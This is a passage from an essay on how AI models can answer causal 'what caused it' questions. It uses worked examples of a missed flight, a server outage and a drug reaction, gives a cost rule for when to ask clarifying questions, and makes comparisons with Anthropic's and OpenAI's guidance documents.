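Mowshowitz contrasts the focus on character and virtue in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* with the Spec's principles and rules of action. Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it. Under an approach based on character, an assistant might ask what a wise and honest friend of both Maya and Tom would say. Such a friend would be unlikely to blame Tom alone after seeing the navigation record, though this too is an inference.

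These principles best fit the rule of necessity, then purpose, because under them a model should keep the facts constant and consider the user's purpose. They don't cover how to choose among several true causes. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. An example like the missed flight, in which every short answer is true and most are unfair, would be more instructive. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

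### "Was it a cause?" and "What was the cause?"

Luis might ask whether the antibiotic was *a* cause of his reaction, or what *the* cause was. To answer the first question, the assistant only needs to know what would have happened without the antibiotic. Luis would probably have been fine, so the answer is "probably, yes". The answer would be the same for his kidneys. What is normal, what he can change and what he already knows matter only when he asks for *the* cause, because the assistant then has to select from several causes.

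Many questions fall between these two forms. "Did the black wire cause the short circuit?" contains neither "a cause" nor "the cause", but the expected answer, "no", suggests that people think it asks which condition to pick out as the cause. A bare "no" could mislead someone who takes it literally into thinking the machine would have short-circuited without the wire, while a bare "yes" could suggest that the wire was in the wrong place. The assistant can avoid both misunderstandings by saying, "The black wire was part of it, but it was where it belonged, and the red wire wasn't."

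When a form or test allows only a one-word answer, the assistant should say yes to "Was it a cause?" for any condition that made a difference. If asked what a typical person would say, it should give the majority's answer. "Did it cause this?" is the hardest to answer in one word. The majority's answer is a sensible default, since most people hear the question that way, but not if something important depends on whether the condition was necessary, as when a worker asks whether he lost his job because of his sex.

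An assistant usually shouldn't correct someone who asks for *the* cause, even though the question can seem to assume that there was only one. This still holds after OpenAI's August 2026 update to the Spec, which clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. When Priya asks for the cause of the outage, she isn't claiming that nothing else mattered, just as someone who asks for the way to the station isn't claiming that only one road goes there. But if she adds, "So we're safe once I renew the certificate," she has drawn a false conclusion, and the assistant should correct it.

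### When to name two causes

Whether an assistant can name just one cause depends partly on how the conditions combined. In a conjunctive structure, where every condition was necessary, naming one well-chosen cause can give the user all they need to prevent a repeat. In a disjunctive structure, where any one condition would have been enough, the assistant should name each of them. If the owner of the kitchen hears only about the pan fire, they may watch every pan from then on and still have a toaster fire. The majority answer is a poor guide here, because people slightly prefer to cite the more normal event, but the other one needs fixing too.

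When an outcome required two conditions, the assistant can ask whether leaving out the second would change what the person does or lead them to believe something false. Priya has already seen the certificate error, but mentioning it shows her why the muted channel mattered. Luis needs to hear about both the antibiotic and his kidneys because each explains why the other was dangerous. Maya needs to hear both causes because naming only one would settle an argument about blame that the facts leave open.

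The same test limits the length of the answer. The size of the main servers would matter to Priya if she were planning next year's budget, but the assistant can leave it out without harming her while she works out how to prevent another unnoticed expiry. It can leave out the sale that brought the visitors for the same reason.

### When to state the purpose, and when to ask

An assistant should state the purpose it has assumed if another likely purpose would lead to a different answer. Priya's list of follow-up work makes her purpose clear. If she had asked the question without context, the assistant could begin, "To stop this happening again, unmute the certificate warnings." If she only needed something to tell customers, she could then see that the answer was for a different purpose.

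A clarifying question is worthwhile when it costs the user less than a wrong guess would. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant has guessed the purpose correctly, *L* the cost of an answer that serves the wrong purpose, and *c* the cost of answering a question. If one question is enough to settle the purpose, the assistant should ask instead of guessing when:

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose the assistant is 80% sure of the user's purpose, a wrong answer would waste ten minutes, and a question would take the user half a minute. Guessing then wastes 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes on average, so asking is better. But often the assistant can serve both possible purposes by adding a sentence to its answer. If that sentence takes ten seconds to read, adding it is better than guessing or asking.

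The assistant can give Maya such an answer: "You reached the gate ten minutes late. You left 20 minutes late and the motorway queue delayed you by another 30. Avoiding just one of these delays would have got you there on time, and an hour's margin would have covered both." She can use this to plan the next trip or to decide what to say to Tom, so the assistant doesn't need to ask which she has in mind.

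The 2025 version of the Spec supports this order of preference. OpenAI told its models to weigh the risk of acting on incomplete information against the burden of asking, and to avoid trivial questions. When a user's intent was unclear, the models were to give a robust answer or a safe guess if they could, state their assumptions, and ask where appropriate.

Asking becomes more important when the assistant will act on the answer. If Priya tells it to fix whatever caused the outage, it has to choose among renewing a certificate, changing the alert settings and paying for more servers. Renewing the certificate takes little effort, and Priya is unlikely to regret it. But a colleague may have muted the channel because it sent hundreds of false alarms a day, so the assistant should check before it turns the alerts back on for the whole team.

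### When people dispute the norm

Maya and Tom agree that Tom should have been ready on time, but they disagree about whether they should have allowed an hour. Someone who thinks an hour is the minimum will see Maya's margin as abnormal and call it a cause, but someone who thinks 40 minutes is plenty will not. Participants with opposing views on abortion and euthanasia similarly disagreed about causes. If an assistant adopts one of the norms without saying so, it takes a side in the quarrel while appearing to report what happened.

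The assistant can avoid this by separating what made a difference from what people should have done. It can say "An hour's margin would have been enough," which is true whichever of them is right, and attribute "You should have allowed an hour" to Tom. An example in the 2025 Spec about the jirga, a council that settles disputes under customary law in Afghanistan, follows a similar pattern. The answer OpenAI approved describes why many communities value these councils and why some of their rulings have drawn criticism. The answer it rejected adds that modern courts should probably replace them.

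The same problem arises in politics. Suppose a health authority closes an emergency ward, and protesters later block the road to the next one. An ambulance arrives late and the patient dies, but would have lived if either the ward or the road had been open. Opponents of the protest will say the protesters caused the death, and opponents of the closure will say the authority did. The majority answer in a survey would depend on the country, and perhaps on the year. An assistant should say that the death depended on both the closure and the blockade. If the blockade was illegal and the closure was not, it should say that too, because what the law forbids is a matter of fact. It can also set out the arguments about whether the law is right, and whether breaking it makes the protesters more to blame than the authority.

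A norm isn't in dispute just because someone denies it. Suppose the colleague who muted the channel says that nobody was supposed to be watching it, but the team's handbook assigns that job to the engineer on call. The assistant should quote the handbook, because presenting the matter as open would be falsely neutral.

If Maya also asks outright whether 40 minutes was too little, the current Spec allows the assistant to give the opinion she is asking for. The assistant might say that an hour is wiser on a motorway where crashes are common. It should present this as planning advice, because its explanation of why they missed the flight does not depend on it.
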